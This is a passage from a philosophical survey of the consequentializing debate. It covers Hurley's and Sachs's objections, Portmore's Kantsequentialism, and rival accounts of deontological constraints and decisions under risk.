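
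Hurley concludes that the two sides should argue about whether all reasons are reasons to bring about outcomes. He suggests they could do so within the framework of best acts, since a consequentialist can use it without giving up her theory. She need only argue that good reasons always favour the act with the highest-ranked outcome. Consequentializing does not settle this, because it begins by translating every reason into a feature of outcomes.

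### Sachs's double-edged sword

Sachs reaches a similar conclusion without Hurley's distinction between best outcomes and best acts. He calls consequentializing a double-edged sword, because a deontologist can accept the ranking that Portmore builds to copy her theory's verdicts. She can agree that Abe has most reason to prefer *Keep*, and that it is always permissible to bring about the outcome one has most reason to prefer, while adding that Abe's act is right because he promised. Her theory then gives the same verdicts as its consequentialist counterpart and is equally compatible with the Compelling Idea.

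Sachs's argument for this compatibility wrongly assumes that consistency is transitive. He says that the deontological theory is consistent with its verdicts, and that the verdicts are consistent with the Compelling Idea, so the theory must be consistent with the Compelling Idea. But "it is raining" is consistent with "it is Tuesday", which is consistent with "it is not raining", and the first and last of these contradict each other. Whether a deontologist can accept the borrowed ranking depends on what else she believes. Sachs notes that the strategy may fail for theories that include their own claims about which outcomes are better, such as rule-consequentialism and W. D. Ross's theory.

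His second strategy avoids the problem. For any set of verdicts, one can write a list of commands in the style of the Ten Commandments, with one command for each verdict. The verdict that it is wrong to kill Jones, for example, becomes "Don't kill Jones". Because the list contains nothing beyond the verdicts, if a consequentialist has shown that the verdicts are compatible with the Compelling Idea, she has shown that the list is too.

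Such a list would be a terrible moral theory, since it could be endless and would not explain any of its commands. But it only has to show that others besides consequentialists can combine a given set of verdicts with the Compelling Idea. To claim an advantage over deontologists, consequentialists need an idea that every deontologist must reject.

Sachs concedes that deontologists can accept the principle that an act is permissible *if* it brings about the highest-ranked outcome, but not that it is permissible *because* it does. A claim about what makes acts right rules out competing claims in a way that an "if" statement does not. For example, someone could hold both that acts are wrong if nobody could reasonably reject the rules against them, and that acts are wrong if they produce less than the best outcome. But she could not hold that each of these facts is the one thing that makes acts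 wrong.

Portmore defines act-consequentialism by its claim about grounding, so he can reply to Hurley that the Compelling Idea includes that claim. On this view, people are attracted to the thought that acts are right *because* of how their outcomes rank. No deontologist can accept this thought, and a list of commands doesn't include it.

Sachs doubts that people find the thought attractive. If Jones stalks and kills an innocent person, saying that his act is wrong because he could have brought about a better state of affairs seems to miss the point. Sachs also asks what "better" means. If it means morally better, permissible acts are presumably morally better than impermissible ones. We would have to know which acts are permissible before we could rank the outcomes, so the ranking could not explain permissibility. If it means better in some non-moral sense, Sachs suspects that few philosophers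 became consequentialists because of it.

Portmore has a reasonable reply to the second point. His ranking depends on the agent's object-given reasons for preferring one outcome to another, which come from the outcomes themselves and not from the benefits of having the preference. If Jones has such reasons to prefer an outcome in which he does not kill, and they don't depend on the wrongness of killing, the explanation is not circular. But the case for consequentialism then depends on a substantive claim about why Jones ought to prefer that outcome. The match in verdicts does not establish that claim, so Portmore's answer to Sachs does not undermine Hurley's main conclusion.

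### When rightness depends on the agent's reasons

The argument so far has assumed that the counterpart gives the same verdicts. Hurley, in *The Consequentializing Argument Against…Consequentializing?* (2022), denies this for Kant's and Aristotle's theories, two of the best-known alternatives to consequentialism. Brown had already argued that satisficing theories and some others have no counterparts, but defenders of consequentializing could treat those as special cases. It would be much harder to dismiss Kant's and Aristotle's theories as implausible.

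Hurley's argument concerns verdicts that depend on *why* someone acts. Kant describes a shopkeeper who charges customers fairly because it is good for business. The shopkeeper does what duty prescribes, but he does not act from duty, which would require acting out of respect for the moral law. Aristotle similarly distinguishes doing a just act from acting justly. A just act is the sort of act a just person would do. To act justly, someone must also know what he is doing, choose the act for its own sake, and act from a settled character.

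Hurley compares this with the difference between true belief and knowledge. Someone who guesses correctly that a train leaves at noon has a true belief, but she doesn't know it, because she has no good reason for her belief. On the traditional account of knowledge, both her belief and her reasons for it matter. Hurley thinks that Kant and Aristotle likewise assess both what a person does and whether he does it for the reasons that justify it.

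He then presents the consequentializer with a dilemma. If she leaves the agent's reasons out of her ranking, her theory cannot match the verdicts that depend on them. If she includes them, her theory matches the verdicts but is no longer a substantive version of consequentialism. Its "best outcome" is simply the one in which the agent does what the target theory requires, for the reasons that theory approves.

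Consequentializers may answer the first half of the dilemma by denying that the disputed verdicts are deontic. They could say that the shopkeeper's act is right and that the complaint about his motive concerns his character. Hurley, in *Against The Tyranny of Outcomes* (2024), replies that this makes the match worthless, because it is easy to match all of a theory's verdicts if you exclude the ones you cannot match. He points out that Kant uses "duty" for a requirement to act out of respect for the law.

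This reply is stronger on some readings of Kant than on others. Barbara Herman defends an interpretation on which some duties concern only what a person does, while others also require acting for the right reasons. Mark Timmons disputes that motives are part of what duty requires. But Hurley doesn't need to show that Herman is right about Kant. The equivalence thesis covers every plausible theory, so a single plausible theory that sometimes required acting for the right reasons would be a counterexample.

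Aristotle's case is less clear. "He did not act justly" criticizes what someone did, but it doesn't obviously mean that he did something forbidden. If deontic verdicts are limited to what is required, permitted or forbidden, a consequentialist has some basis for leaving this judgment out.

### Paying for coffee

Hurley's main test case is Derek Parfit's gangster, who has no regard for other people but pays for his coffee. In Hurley's version, the gangster checks that the security camera is on before paying. A decent customer, by contrast, pays because she owes the barista the money. On one possible target theory, both do the right act, but only the decent customer acts as she is required to, because the theory requires people to pay for the right reason.

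One copy ranks outcomes only by whether the customer pays. Another also takes account of the customer's reason.

| What the customer does | Is it the right act? | Does it meet the full requirement? | Rank if only payment counts | Rank if reasons count too |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pays because the barista is owed the money | Yes | Yes | First | First |
| Pays because the camera is on | Yes | No | First | Second |
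| Leaves without paying | No | No | Second | Third |

The ranking by payment does not distinguish the gangster from the decent customer, so it misses the verdict that the gangster fails to meet the full requirement. The ranking that includes reasons captures that verdict, but on its own it misses the verdict that he did the right act, because a higher-ranked outcome was available. Copying both kinds of verdict therefore requires both rankings.

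She also has to assume that the gangster could have paid for the right reason. Consequentialists compare an act only with its available alternatives. If the gangster cannot make himself care about what he owes, paying because of the camera is the best he can do, even on the ranking that includes reasons. This need not be a problem for someone copying Kant, because Kantians who think that duty requires the right motive also think that people are able to act from it.

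With these adjustments the verdicts match, so the argument now depends on the second half of the dilemma. Hurley says that the new ranking is just the target theory in different terms. When the decent customer pays because she owes the money, one constitutive consequence is that someone has paid because she owed the money. The ranking puts this consequence first because the target theory requires paying for that reason.

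But this complaint applies to any ranking that someone derives from a list of verdicts, whether or not the verdicts depend on reasons. It is the earlier objection about the Explanatory Thought applied to a new case, and it doesn't show that the ranking *must* lack independent support. A consequentialist might argue that any decent person would prefer to pay out of concern for the barista rather than out of fear, and that this preference makes sense before we ask what anyone is required to do.

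The book contains a better argument for the second half of the dilemma. On the Kantian view, the decent customer pays because she owes the barista the money, and that same reason justifies paying. On the consequentialist view, paying is justified because it brings about the highest-ranked outcome. The consequentialist can still say that it is *good* for customers to be moved by what they owe, because outcomes rank higher when they are. But Hurley distinguishes a reason that it is good for people to act on from a reason that justifies the act. The consequentialist copy can require the customer to have the Kantian's motive, but it explains differently why that motive is the right one.

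This identifies a real difference in how the theories explain rightness. But the copy can still match the target theory's verdicts about the gangster, so Hurley has not shown that the two theories must disagree about any case. Portmore could accept the result, since he already thinks that a target theory and its counterpart give competing explanations. Dreier could accept the other half of Hurley's diagnosis, that the copy "merely reproduces" the target theory, since he believes this about every successful copy. The dilemma is most damaging to the view that copying can turn Kantian ethics into a form of consequentialism without changing anything that matters in it.

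Portmore does not make that claim in his recent work. In a 2023 paper he defends what he calls Kantsequentialism, which starts from a duty to respect people as ends in themselves. He understands respect as a feeling that disposes someone to treat others in certain ways, such as reasoning with them instead of manipulating them. On his view, people also have a duty to perform the act whose prospect they ought most to prefer. Someone who respects others ought to prefer not to treat them as mere means, so she ought to act accordingly.

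Portmore's theory gives motives a larger role than most forms of consequentialism do, and Hurley considers whether it escapes his dilemma. He concludes that it doesn't match Kant's verdicts, because Kant would reject the duty to act on preferences about outcomes. But he acknowledges that Portmore is not trying to match them all. Portmore hopes to preserve much of what is attractive in Kantian ethics within a theory he has independent reasons to accept. Hurley's objection to the copying argument leaves that project open, though Portmore has to defend those independent reasons.

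### Replies from consequentialists

Cummiskey agrees with much of this in *Paul Hurley, Against the Tyranny of Outcomes*, a review published in *Utilitas* in March 2026. He is himself a consequentialist, known for arguing that Kant's basic principles do not justify constraints. He thinks Hurley replies convincingly to the consequentializers, and that deontologists can accept that it is always right to do what is best. His criticisms concern Hurley's broader attack on consequentialism.

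Cummiskey argues that Hurley's book begs the question. Hurley treats it as obvious from the start that consequentialism is unacceptable, and assumes that Kantians and Aristotelians have sound justifications for constraints. If they do, then of course the best act may not have the best outcome. But many consequentialists became consequentialists because they examined those justifications and found them inadequate. Cummiskey cites Shelly Kagan, who works through the possible rationales for constraints at length in *The Limits of Morality*. Hurley does not answer such detailed arguments by rebutting a quick argument from the Compelling Idea.

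Cummiskey also thinks Hurley confuses a decision procedure with an account of what makes acts right. John Stuart Mill held that an act can be right because of its consequences even if the agent was not thinking about them. On some matters people do more good by following rules or acting from habit. The practice of promising, for instance, is useful only if people treat their promises as binding instead of recalculating the consequences each time. A consequentialist therefore has her own reasons to want the barista's customers to think about what they owe, and this need not be a concession to common sense.

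The distinction explains why a consequentialist might recommend the decent customer's motive, but it does not fully answer Hurley. He objects that such an account shows only why it is useful for people to *treat* a debt as a reason to pay, not why the debt *is* a reason. His target is Philip Pettit, who argues that people who want good outcomes should develop dispositions to be honest, respectful and loyal. Hurley says that Pettit gives good reasons of the wrong kind, because they are reasons to be a certain sort of person and not reasons for the acts themselves.

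Cummiskey replies that this assumes what Hurley needs to prove. If consequentialism is true, the good that comes from an act or a practice is the right kind of reason, and deontologists appeal to the wrong kind. Neither side can settle the dispute by pointing out that the verdicts match. Hurley must argue that debts and promises justify acts directly, and the consequentialist must argue that they do so only through the outcomes.

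Hurley draws part of his argument from the philosophy of action. On the standard story of action, people act on desires, and every desire is a desire to make some state of affairs real. Hurley thinks this theory leads naturally to consequentialism, since it makes every reason for acting a reason to bring something about. He spends much of the book arguing against the standard story. Cummiskey notes that this strategy could backfire, because many philosophers accept the standard story, and if Hurley is right about what it implies, those who continue to accept it have gained an argument for consequentialism.

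## Whether the ranking explains the wrongness or the wrongness explains the ranking

Suppose a gang will kill five strangers unless you kill a sixth person, Lena. Many people think it would be wrong to kill her. In the outcome *Refuse*, you leave Lena alone and the gang kills the five. In the outcome *Kill*, you kill Lena and the five live. To match the common verdict, a consequentialist such as Portmore says that killing Lena is wrong because you ought to prefer *Refuse*.

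A deontologist can agree that you ought to prefer *Refuse* but reverse the consequentialist's explanation by holding that you ought to prefer it because killing Lena is wrong. The two explanations cannot both be correct, since a fact cannot help to explain itself. Other deontologists deny that you ought to prefer *Refuse*. They think you might have good reason to prefer *Kill* even though it would be wrong to bring it about.

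### The objection from Carritt and Ross

According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, E. F. Carritt (1928) and W. D. Ross (1939) raised early forms of the objection that consequentialists reverse the true explanation. Both argued that even if breaking a promise is a bad thing to happen, we should think it bad only because it is wrong.

The gang case shows why this is a problem for a consequentialist. Suppose a falling roof tile kills Lena just before the deadline, and the gang, satisfied, lets the five go. Her death is terrible, but you could reasonably prefer this outcome to *Refuse*. The same people live and die in *Kill*, so if *Kill* ranks below *Refuse*, it must be because you kill her. Carritt and Ross would say that your killing her is especially bad only because it is wrong. If so, the ranking depends on the wrongness and cannot explain it.

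The objection assumes that only the killing's wrongness could make it rank so low. A consequentialist can answer by finding some other feature of the killing that gives you a reason to prefer *Refuse*. Portmore thinks there is one, and he also argues more generally that what you have reason to prefer explains what you have reason to do.

### The teleological conception of reasons

On the teleological conception of reasons, people's reasons for doing things derive from their reasons for preferring some outcomes to others. Portmore's case for it, and for the consequentialist conclusion he draws from it, runs roughly as follows:

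1. Whenever people act intentionally, they aim to make the world go a certain way.
2. So a reason to do an act is a reason to pursue some end that the act would achieve.
3. The ends people ought to have, and how much each one matters, determine which outcomes they ought to prefer.
4. So people have most reason to do the act whose outcome they ought most to prefer.
5. The reasons for and against an act determine whether it is right or wrong.
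6. So an act is right or wrong because of the agent's reasons for preferring its outcome to the alternatives, or the alternatives to it.

The first premise is less demanding than it sounds, because the aim can be the act itself, as when someone runs just to run. Portmore quotes both Mill and Kant saying that every action has an end.

The step from the first claim to the second is more doubtful. Suppose you collect a friend from the airport because you promised to. Your aim is to get her home, but your reason seems to be a past promise, which your driving does not bring about. Portmore can say that the promise is a reason to adopt the end of collecting her. He cites the Kant scholar Allen Wood, who says the reason for setting an end is also the reason for the action. But a deontologist can accept Wood's remark and say that the promise is a reason both to adopt the end and to make the journey,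 and that neither reason depends on which outcome you ought to prefer.

Portmore adds that constraints look paradoxical unless there are suitable ends that you ought to have. If the only relevant end you ought to have were to minimize killings, killing Lena would achieve it and refusing would thwart it, so it would be hard to see why you should refuse. The puzzle goes away if you also ought to have the end of not killing her yourself.

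Portmore also argues that his view is simpler than Nozick's, on which constraints are absolute limits on what people may do in pursuit of any end. Someone who rightly breaks a trivial promise to save a life should still feel some regret, which suggests that keeping promises is one of the ends she ought to have. And if she can save a life without violating any constraint, she ought to do so, presumably because saving lives is another of those ends. Portmore thinks that Nozick's followers should accept all this. If they do, he says, the ends people ought to have are enough to give the right verdicts, and the absolute limits are unnecessary.

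Another of his arguments concerns borderline violations of a constraint. Suppose Lupe said at a party that she would vote for a certain candidate, and there is no fact about whether she was promising or only predicting. If a constraint forbids breaking promises, there seems to be no fact about whether she may vote for someone else. On Portmore's view, one of Lupe's ends should be that she has definitely not broken a promise. She can weigh this against the benefit of electing a better candidate, so there can be a definite answer about how she may vote.

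These arguments count against absolute limits much more than against Ross, who thinks people must weigh their duties against each other. Portmore takes no stand on theories like Ross's when he makes these arguments. He even says he sees no substantive difference between having a weighty moral reason not to kill and being required to adopt the weighty end of not killing. If he is right, a deontologist who weighs reasons can claim most of the same advantages.

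### Clean hands and the victim's claim

Emet (2010), in *Agent-Relative Restrictions and Agent-Relative Value*, objects that a relative ranking emphasizes the wrong person. The ranking implies that you ought to regard your killing Lena as worse than the gang's killing five people. Emet thinks this exaggerates your importance and makes the constraint look like a concern for keeping your hands clean.

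He supports the charge by comparing wrongdoing with good deeds. Suppose either you or Jane could help John, a stranger to you both, and Jane would help him slightly more. It would be vain to prefer that you help him instead. But if you shouldn't especially favour your own good deeds, it is unclear why you should be especially averse to your own wrongs.

Emet thinks the constraint comes from the victim. Suppose you foresee that unless you break a woman's leg, she will go on a trip and break both legs in an accident. You may not break her leg against her will, even though she would be better off if you did. Your reason not to is therefore her status as a person, or her claim against you not to be treated this way, rather than just concern for how her life goes.

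Such claims are about what people do. Lena can demand that you not kill her, but she generally can't demand that you prefer one outcome to another. Emet concludes that you might be required to refuse to kill her even if you ought to favour the outcome in which you do.

Portmore's approach relies on reasons for preference, which in some cases clearly differ from person to person. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy gives the example of Sergio, who can rescue only one of two groups from drowning. If your child is in the smaller group, you ought to prefer that Sergio rescue that group, even if he ought to rescue the larger one. Emet accepts that parents have reasons of this kind, because being a parent involves special concern for one's own child. But a constraint does not require you to be more concerned about Lena's welfare than about the welfare of the five. He therefore asks what reason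 you could have to prefer *Refuse*, other than a self-interested wish to avoid guilt or punishment.

Christopher Howard made a similar objection in his 2021 paper "Consequentialists Must Kill". According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, he argues that your reasons not to use Lena come from her value, and so do not derive from reasons for preferring some outcomes to others. He thinks consequentialists have to appeal instead to a self-indulgent preference for keeping your own hands clean.

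### Preferring the outcome of a wrong act

It may seem odd that you ought to prefer *Kill* and yet must not kill Lena. Richard Yetter Chappell, a philosopher who is not a deontologist, argues in *Preferring to Act Wrongly* (2021) that this combination leaves constraints with little force. He compares a constraint to a diet. A dieter can be tempted by chocolate cake and still think it better to refuse. But if she thinks eating the cake is preferable all things considered, she must think the diet matters less than the cake. Similarly, if you ought all things considered to prefer *Kill*, the constraint against killing Lena cannot matter very much.

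Chappell concludes that deontologists should say you ought to prefer *Refuse*, but this does not commit them to Portmore's explanation. *Preferring to Act Wrongly* points out that reasons for action can correspond to reasons for preference without deriving from them. A deontologist can say that you ought to prefer *Refuse* because you have decisive reason not to kill Lena. Carritt and Ross held a similar view about broken promises.

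Emet could reply that Chappell assumes too close a connection between what matters and what people ought to prefer. A commenter on the post made a similar point on Kant's behalf, saying that obligation simply is what it is for something to matter morally. The example of the father who must turn in his daughter also suggests that people can rightly prefer the outcome of a wrong act. Chappell's argument is therefore unlikely to convince someone who already separates preference from duty. It matters here because it gives deontologists a way to accept the preference for *Refuse* without accepting consequentialism.

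As in Abe's case, an agent-relative ranking lets a bystander hope that you kill Lena, even though you should prefer not to. Chappell rejects this difference in a follow-up post, *Why Constraints are Agent Neutral* (2021). If bystanders should also prefer that you not kill her, your special responsibility for your own acts cannot fully explain the preference, because bystanders do not share that responsibility.

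### A status that nobody can promote

Kamm explains how a constraint could come from the victim by treating inviolability as a status that nobody's acts can change. If morality permitted you to kill Lena, it would also permit others to kill any of the six, Lena or the five, to prevent more killings. If morality forbids it, nobody may kill any of them for that purpose. Killing Lena would save the five, but it wouldn't make anyone more inviolable.

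Inviolability can come in degrees. Portmore explains that a person is more inviolable if others may murder them only to save at least 1,000 lives than if others may do so to save 999. The degree depends on what morality permits, not on how many murders take place. In a doctoral thesis on constraints, Bruns (2021) argues that deontologists need a value of this general kind, which people cannot further by minimizing harm. Otherwise it seems rational to minimize harm, even by inflicting some.

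But the appeal to status does not settle whether you may kill Lena. Emet mentions a rival conception of status, discussed by Shelly Kagan, on which people are "unignorable" instead of inviolable. If you were required to save the five even by killing, they would have a stronger claim to other people's help than they have under the constraint. Emet finds this conception less intuitive but treats it as a serious alternative. A defender of constraints must therefore explain why it is more important for people to be inviolable than unignorable.

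Kamm's account also makes it harder to derive the constraint from a ranking, because Lena has the same status in *Refuse* and in *Kill*. The outcomes differ because in *Kill* you act against her status. A consequentialist who wants to use Kamm's idea has to explain why you should prefer not to do that, without assuming that it is wrong.

### Whether acting is just producing outcomes

Muñoz (2020), in *The Rejection of Consequentializing*, attacks the view of action behind Portmore's argument. He argues that consequentialism is compelling only if acting is simply producing an outcome, and that consequentializers cannot accept this view if they rank killing below letting die.

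To support the first claim, Muñoz compares action with belief. Suppose a despot offers you a fortune to believe that 2 + 2 = 5. The money might be a reason to make yourself believe it, perhaps through hypnosis, but it is the wrong kind of reason for the belief itself. Belief is supposed to fit the facts, and few people are persuaded that you may always believe whatever would have the best results. Muñoz thinks some acts, such as keeping a promise or respecting someone's right, are also responses to a situation. If so, there are "responsive" reasons for action, which come from the situation, as well as "telic" reasons, which come from outcomes. A responsive reason could make it wrong to bring about the best outcome.

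His second claim is that consequentializers already rely on a distinction that outcomes cannot explain. A hypothetical villain can make people vanish just by thinking. In one case, five people are about to vanish, and he saves them by making a sixth person vanish. In another, all six are about to vanish, and he can save either the five or the one. He saves the five. Both acts have the same effects, since five people survive and one does not, yet deontologists say that he kills someone in the first case and only lets someone die in the second.

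If acting is just producing outcomes, Muñoz argues, the villain does the same thing in both cases. A consequentializer will say that the outcomes differ because only one includes a killing. But this assumes that only one of the acts is a killing, which is what needs explaining. A more natural explanation is that in the first case the sixth person was safe until the villain intervened. This is a fact about the situation he was responding to, and if such facts can make an act worse, it is hard to rule out responsive reasons.

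Portmore does not have to accept the view of action that Muñoz attacks. His first premise is that every intentional act has an aim, which could be true even if there is more to an act than producing what it aims at. But this weaker premise does not rule out responsive reasons, so it gives less support to the claim that all reasons for action come from ends. Portmore's best reply is that facts about the situation help to determine which ends people ought to have. In his own theory, Kantsequentialism, the value of persons plays this role.

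### Respect first, then the ranking

Portmore agrees with Emet and Howard that the constraint comes ultimately from the victim. In the gang case, his explanation has five steps:

1. Lena is a person, meaning a being who can use reason to set and pursue her own ends, and this gives her a value that calls for respect.
2. So you ought to respect her.
3. So you ought to adopt the end of not treating her as a mere means.
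4. This end generally has priority over reducing the number of killings, so you ought to prefer *Refuse* to *Kill*.
5. Killing Lena is wrong because you ought to prefer the outcome of refusing.

People should respect the value in the first step wherever it already exists, rather than try to produce as much of it as possible. It would be wrong, for example, to kill one person to bring several happier people into existence. For Portmore, respect is primarily an attitude.

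He defines treating someone as a mere means without mentioning wrongness. You treat a person as a means if you act toward her to achieve an end and intend her presence, participation or destruction to contribute to that end. You treat her as a *mere* means if she also has not freely given informed consent and can reasonably refuse it. She can reasonably refuse if she threatens nobody and has at least as much at stake as any other individual.

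Portmore illustrates the test with headaches. If you give Juan a severe headache to spare several people mild ones, you treat him as a mere means, since none of them would suffer as much as he does. If the headache would save the others from being killed, he cannot reasonably refuse. Lena, however, threatens nobody and stands to lose her life, just as each of the five does, so she can reasonably refuse. Their number does not matter, because the test compares people one at a time.

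Portmore can now answer Carritt and Ross. You ought to prefer *Refuse* because killing Lena would be using her in a way she can reasonably refuse, and we can establish this without first deciding whether killing her is wrong.

Portmore can also answer Howard's argument about the source of the reasons. He points out that if something derives ultimately from a person's value, it is a fallacy to infer that it does not also derive from a preference. A town's water can come from a mountain lake and still arrive through a pipe. In Portmore's theory, Lena's value is the source of the constraint, and the preference for *Refuse* is an intermediate step.

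The theory leaves out Kant's claim that persons have a dignity that nothing else can outweigh. Portmore rejects this claim because it would forbid using one person as a mere means even to save billions of lives. On his view, you ought to murder one person if that is the only way to prevent hundreds of murders by others, or dozens of future murders by yourself. Someone who thinks people are strictly inviolable will therefore not find the theory an adequate replacement for Kant's.

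In his later book project, Portmore extends the theory to the rest of morality. Besides respecting persons, people ought to promote the general good, give special weight to certain relationships, and avoid risking disasters. These required ends and the ends people choose for themselves determine which outcomes they should prefer, and therefore what they should do.

Portmore adapts a case from Emet to show that Kantsequentialism does not require people to keep their hands clean. You have given Valentino two units of a slow poison. Yasmin has given Vladimir and Vasily one unit each, which is enough to kill them. You then obtain two units of antidote, each of which counteracts one unit of poison. You can save Valentino, and so avoid becoming a murderer, or save Yasmin's two victims. If you aimed to keep your hands clean, you would have to save Valentino. Kantsequentialism can require you to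 save the other two, because you have already treated Valentino as a mere means and nothing you do now can change that.

The example shows that the theory need not require you to minimize the murders you commit. But it still requires you to care more about not using Lena yourself than about stopping the gang from using five others. Portmore defends this by appealing to Bernard Williams's idea that people are more responsible for what they do than for what others do. This seems a fair reply to the charge of self-indulgence, since Emet also thinks that Lena's claim gives you a special reason not to kill her.

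Emet and Portmore still disagree about whether the claim extends to your preferences. Suppose you refuse to kill Lena but wish you had. On Emet's account, you have given her what she could demand from you. On Portmore's, you owe her respect as an attitude, and someone who fully respected her would also prefer not to use her. The case for Kantsequentialism is stronger if respect begins with how people regard each other than if it begins with how they treat each other.

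### Killing to make up for one's own killings

Kamm uses what she calls the Guilty Agent Case to raise a further problem. Someone has planted a bomb that will kill five people. He can save them only by shooting a bystander and placing the body over the bomb. Intuitively, he may not do this. Kamm argues that if the constraint concerned the relation between a killer and his own victims, he should shoot the bystander, since he would then have killed one person instead of five.

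Portmore replies that the relation that matters is treating someone as a mere means, and that the agent treated all five this way when he planted the bomb, even if it never goes off. Shooting the bystander would raise the number of people he has treated as mere means from five to six, so if his end is to keep that number as low as possible, he should not shoot. The reply depends on counting how many people have been treated this way instead of how many die, which fits a theory that starts from respect.

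It does not cover killings that the agent has not yet begun. A reader of Portmore's post imagined an oracle who tells you that unless you murder one person now, you will murder five later, and suggested that the ranking would have to be relative to a time as well as to an agent. Portmore answers a similar case without making the ranking relative to time. If you could refrain both now and later, your best course is to murder nobody, which requires refraining now. If murdering now were the only way to avoid the later murders, he doubts that you would commit those as freely as today's, so they might not be morally comparable.

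Portmore thinks promises favour his view over an explanation based only on victims. Joe has promised to help Mark, Bill and Frank move house, but finds that he must break either his promise to Mark or his promises to Bill and Frank. It seems he should break his promise to Mark. But he should not break it to enable someone else, David, to keep promises to Bill and Frank. Portmore attributes the difference to Joe's special responsibility for his own promises. He argues that if the constraint rested on people's inviolability, Joe would have to keep his promise to Mark in both cases.

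The argument is less persuasive when applied to killing. A deontologist could say that Joe's three promises conflict and that he should keep two instead of one. Joe does not use Mark to help the others, whereas the man with the bomb would have to use a bystander. The deontologist might then explain the constraint against killing by the victim's status, and the duty to keep promises by the relationship between the people involved.

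Portmore considers such a division and doubts anyone can draw it clearly. If you lock someone in a room without water and he dies, you may have violated a general constraint against killing, or a special duty to provide for someone you have made dependent on you. Portmore also thinks a single explanation of all constraints would be more satisfying. That is some reason to prefer his theory, but a difficult borderline case does not show that killing and promise-breaking are wrong for the same reason.

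### Whether the theory is still consequentialist

Kantsequentialism counts as act-consequentialism on Portmore's definition, which classifies theories by their right-making feature rather than their deeper rationale. He allows the ranking of outcomes to depend on anything except whether the acts that produce them are right or wrong. In his theory, the rightness of an attitude, respect, helps to explain the ranking, and the ranking explains the rightness of acts. Portmore thinks the common claim that consequentialists put the good before the right, and deontologists the reverse, is too simple.

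Some readers of Portmore's post thought his definition included too much. One pointed out that a theory could rank outcomes by whether the agent follows the best set of rules, which would make a form of rule-consequentialism count as act-consequentialism. Another accepted that Kantsequentialism is consequentialist but denied that it is deontological. This reader said that deontologists such as Ross think a promise can itself make an act right, whereas Portmore's theory only mimics deontology by using respect to rank outcomes. Portmore says that the label matters little to him and that he mainly wants to show the theory's advantages over absolute constraints.

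A more substantial question is why the explanation needs the ranking at all. Portmore describes respect as including a disposition not to treat people as mere means. A Kantian could therefore argue that you ought to respect Lena and so must not kill her, without mentioning which outcome you ought to prefer.

Portmore replies that treating someone as a mere means is not always wrong. If killing Lena were the only way to prevent millions of murders, you would be permitted to do it, although you would still be using her. He concludes that the killing in the gang case is wrong because of how it compares with the alternative, given everything else you ought to care about.

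But Ross can make that comparison too. He can say that your duty not to harm Lena outweighs your duty to help the five but would not outweigh a duty to help millions. The killing is then wrong because the stronger duty forbids it, and you ought to prefer *Refuse* for the same reason. To rule out this explanation, Portmore needs his earlier claim that reasons for acting come from reasons for preferring outcomes. Someone who accepts that claim can use Kantsequentialism to base a constraint on the victim's value, but Kantsequentialism gives Ross no reason to accept the claim.

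## How theories that agree so far can part in new cases

If two theories give the same verdict in every possible case, they will also agree about any new case, because a case that nobody has met before is still a possible case.

But nobody knows every verdict a theory implies. People work from a limited set of verdicts, a few principles, and their beliefs about what those principles imply, so explanations can still affect new verdicts. Two theories may agree only about the cases people have judged so far. They may not cover some kinds of case, such as acts with uncertain results, until someone extends them. Or someone may revise a belief that connects a theory's explanation with its verdicts.

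### Two people who refuse to lie

Suppose Rosa and Owen both refuse to deceive anyone in every familiar case. Neither would hide a car's faults from a buyer or tell one lie to stop two other people from lying. Rosa refuses because she thinks the respect she owes people rules out deceiving anyone who would object. Owen refuses because, when he ranks outcomes, he counts his own deceptions as so bad that no ordinary benefit makes up for one.

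Rosa and Owen have a friend who is about to turn forty and has often said that she loves surprises. The friend's sister is planning a surprise party and asks them to tell the friend they are busy that evening. Rosa agrees, since the friend would welcome the trick, but Owen declines because he would still be deceiving her.

Later they visit a museum where visitors must enter a date of birth on a screen to see the opening hours. The machine stores nothing, and no person will see the answer. Rosa types a false date, since she doesn't owe the screen respect. What Owen should do depends on whether his ranking penalizes every false statement he makes or only those that deceive people. He never had to decide this before, because he was always addressing a person.

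At least three rules fit the familiar cases:

| Rule | Familiar lies | Surprise party | Museum screen |
|---|---|---|---|
| Never deceive people or machines | Wrong | Wrong | Wrong |
| Never deceive a person | Wrong | Wrong | Permitted |
| Never deceive a person who would object | Wrong | Permitted | Permitted |

A verdict about the party would eliminate some of these rules, but others would still fit. For example, a friend may hate the idea of a surprise but always enjoy it afterwards, and the third rule does not specify whether her present objection or her later approval counts. However long the list of judged cases grows, it will fit several rules that give different verdicts on some further case. The same is true when engineers train a machine on a finite list of verdicts.

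Rosa's reason also applies to acts that involve no deception. Suppose a salesman presses a grieving man to sign a contract but tells him nothing false. Rosa can object that this is disrespectful. If Owen's ranking penalizes only deception, it gives him no reason to object.

Rosa and Owen disagree in these cases because different features matter in their theories, not because she is a deontologist and he is a consequentialist. If Owen instead gave the lowest rank to outcomes in which he treats someone disrespectfully, he would agree with Rosa about the party, the screen and the contract. A counterpart derived from all of Rosa's verdicts would also match her theory in these cases.

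### From known outcomes to risky acts

Brown formally describes a moral theory as a way of choosing among whole possible worlds, as if the agent knew exactly what each option would lead to. Two theories could agree on every such choice before anyone had worked out what either implies about risk. For example, if it is always wrong to kill an innocent person, it is not obvious whether it is wrong to take a tiny risk of killing one.

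The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Moral Decision-Making Under Uncertainty* uses a case from Frank Jackson to show that a ranking of outcomes is not enough. Jill is a doctor whose patient has a minor skin complaint. Drug A will probably relieve it without curing it completely. One of drugs B and C would cure it completely and the other would kill him, but she can't tell which is which. Jill should prescribe drug A, even though she knows that one of the other drugs would do better. To explain why, we need to know how much worse death is than a partial cure, and a ranking shows only that it is worse.

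The standard method is to give each outcome a number, called its utility, and multiply it by the outcome's probability. The sum of these products is the act's expected utility, and the agent should choose the act with the highest sum. If a complete cure scores 100, a partial cure 90 and death −100, drug A has an expected utility of 90, assuming its partial cure is certain, and drugs B and C each have an expected utility of 0. The numbers can measure the strength of the reasons for bringing an outcome about, including reasons that apply only to the agent, instead of how good the outcome is.

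Seth Lazar, a deontologist, uses consequentializing to work out what his own theory implies about risky acts. He first constructs a ranking of outcomes that reproduces his theory's verdicts about acts whose outcomes are known. He then assigns utilities to the outcomes and weights them by probability. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy quotes him as saying in 2017 that his interest in consequentializing is "purely instrumental". He does not think that the ranking explains why acts are right.

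In *Duty and Doubt*, Lazar argues that deontologists can accept the main assumptions behind this method. They can compare the strength of reasons and discount each by the probability that it applies. But they should not defend the method by saying that it produces the best results in the long run, because a constraint can forbid an act that has good results. Lazar also notes that engineers already use decision theory to build artificial agents, and warns that without a deontological version, the AI agents of the future "will all be consequentialists".

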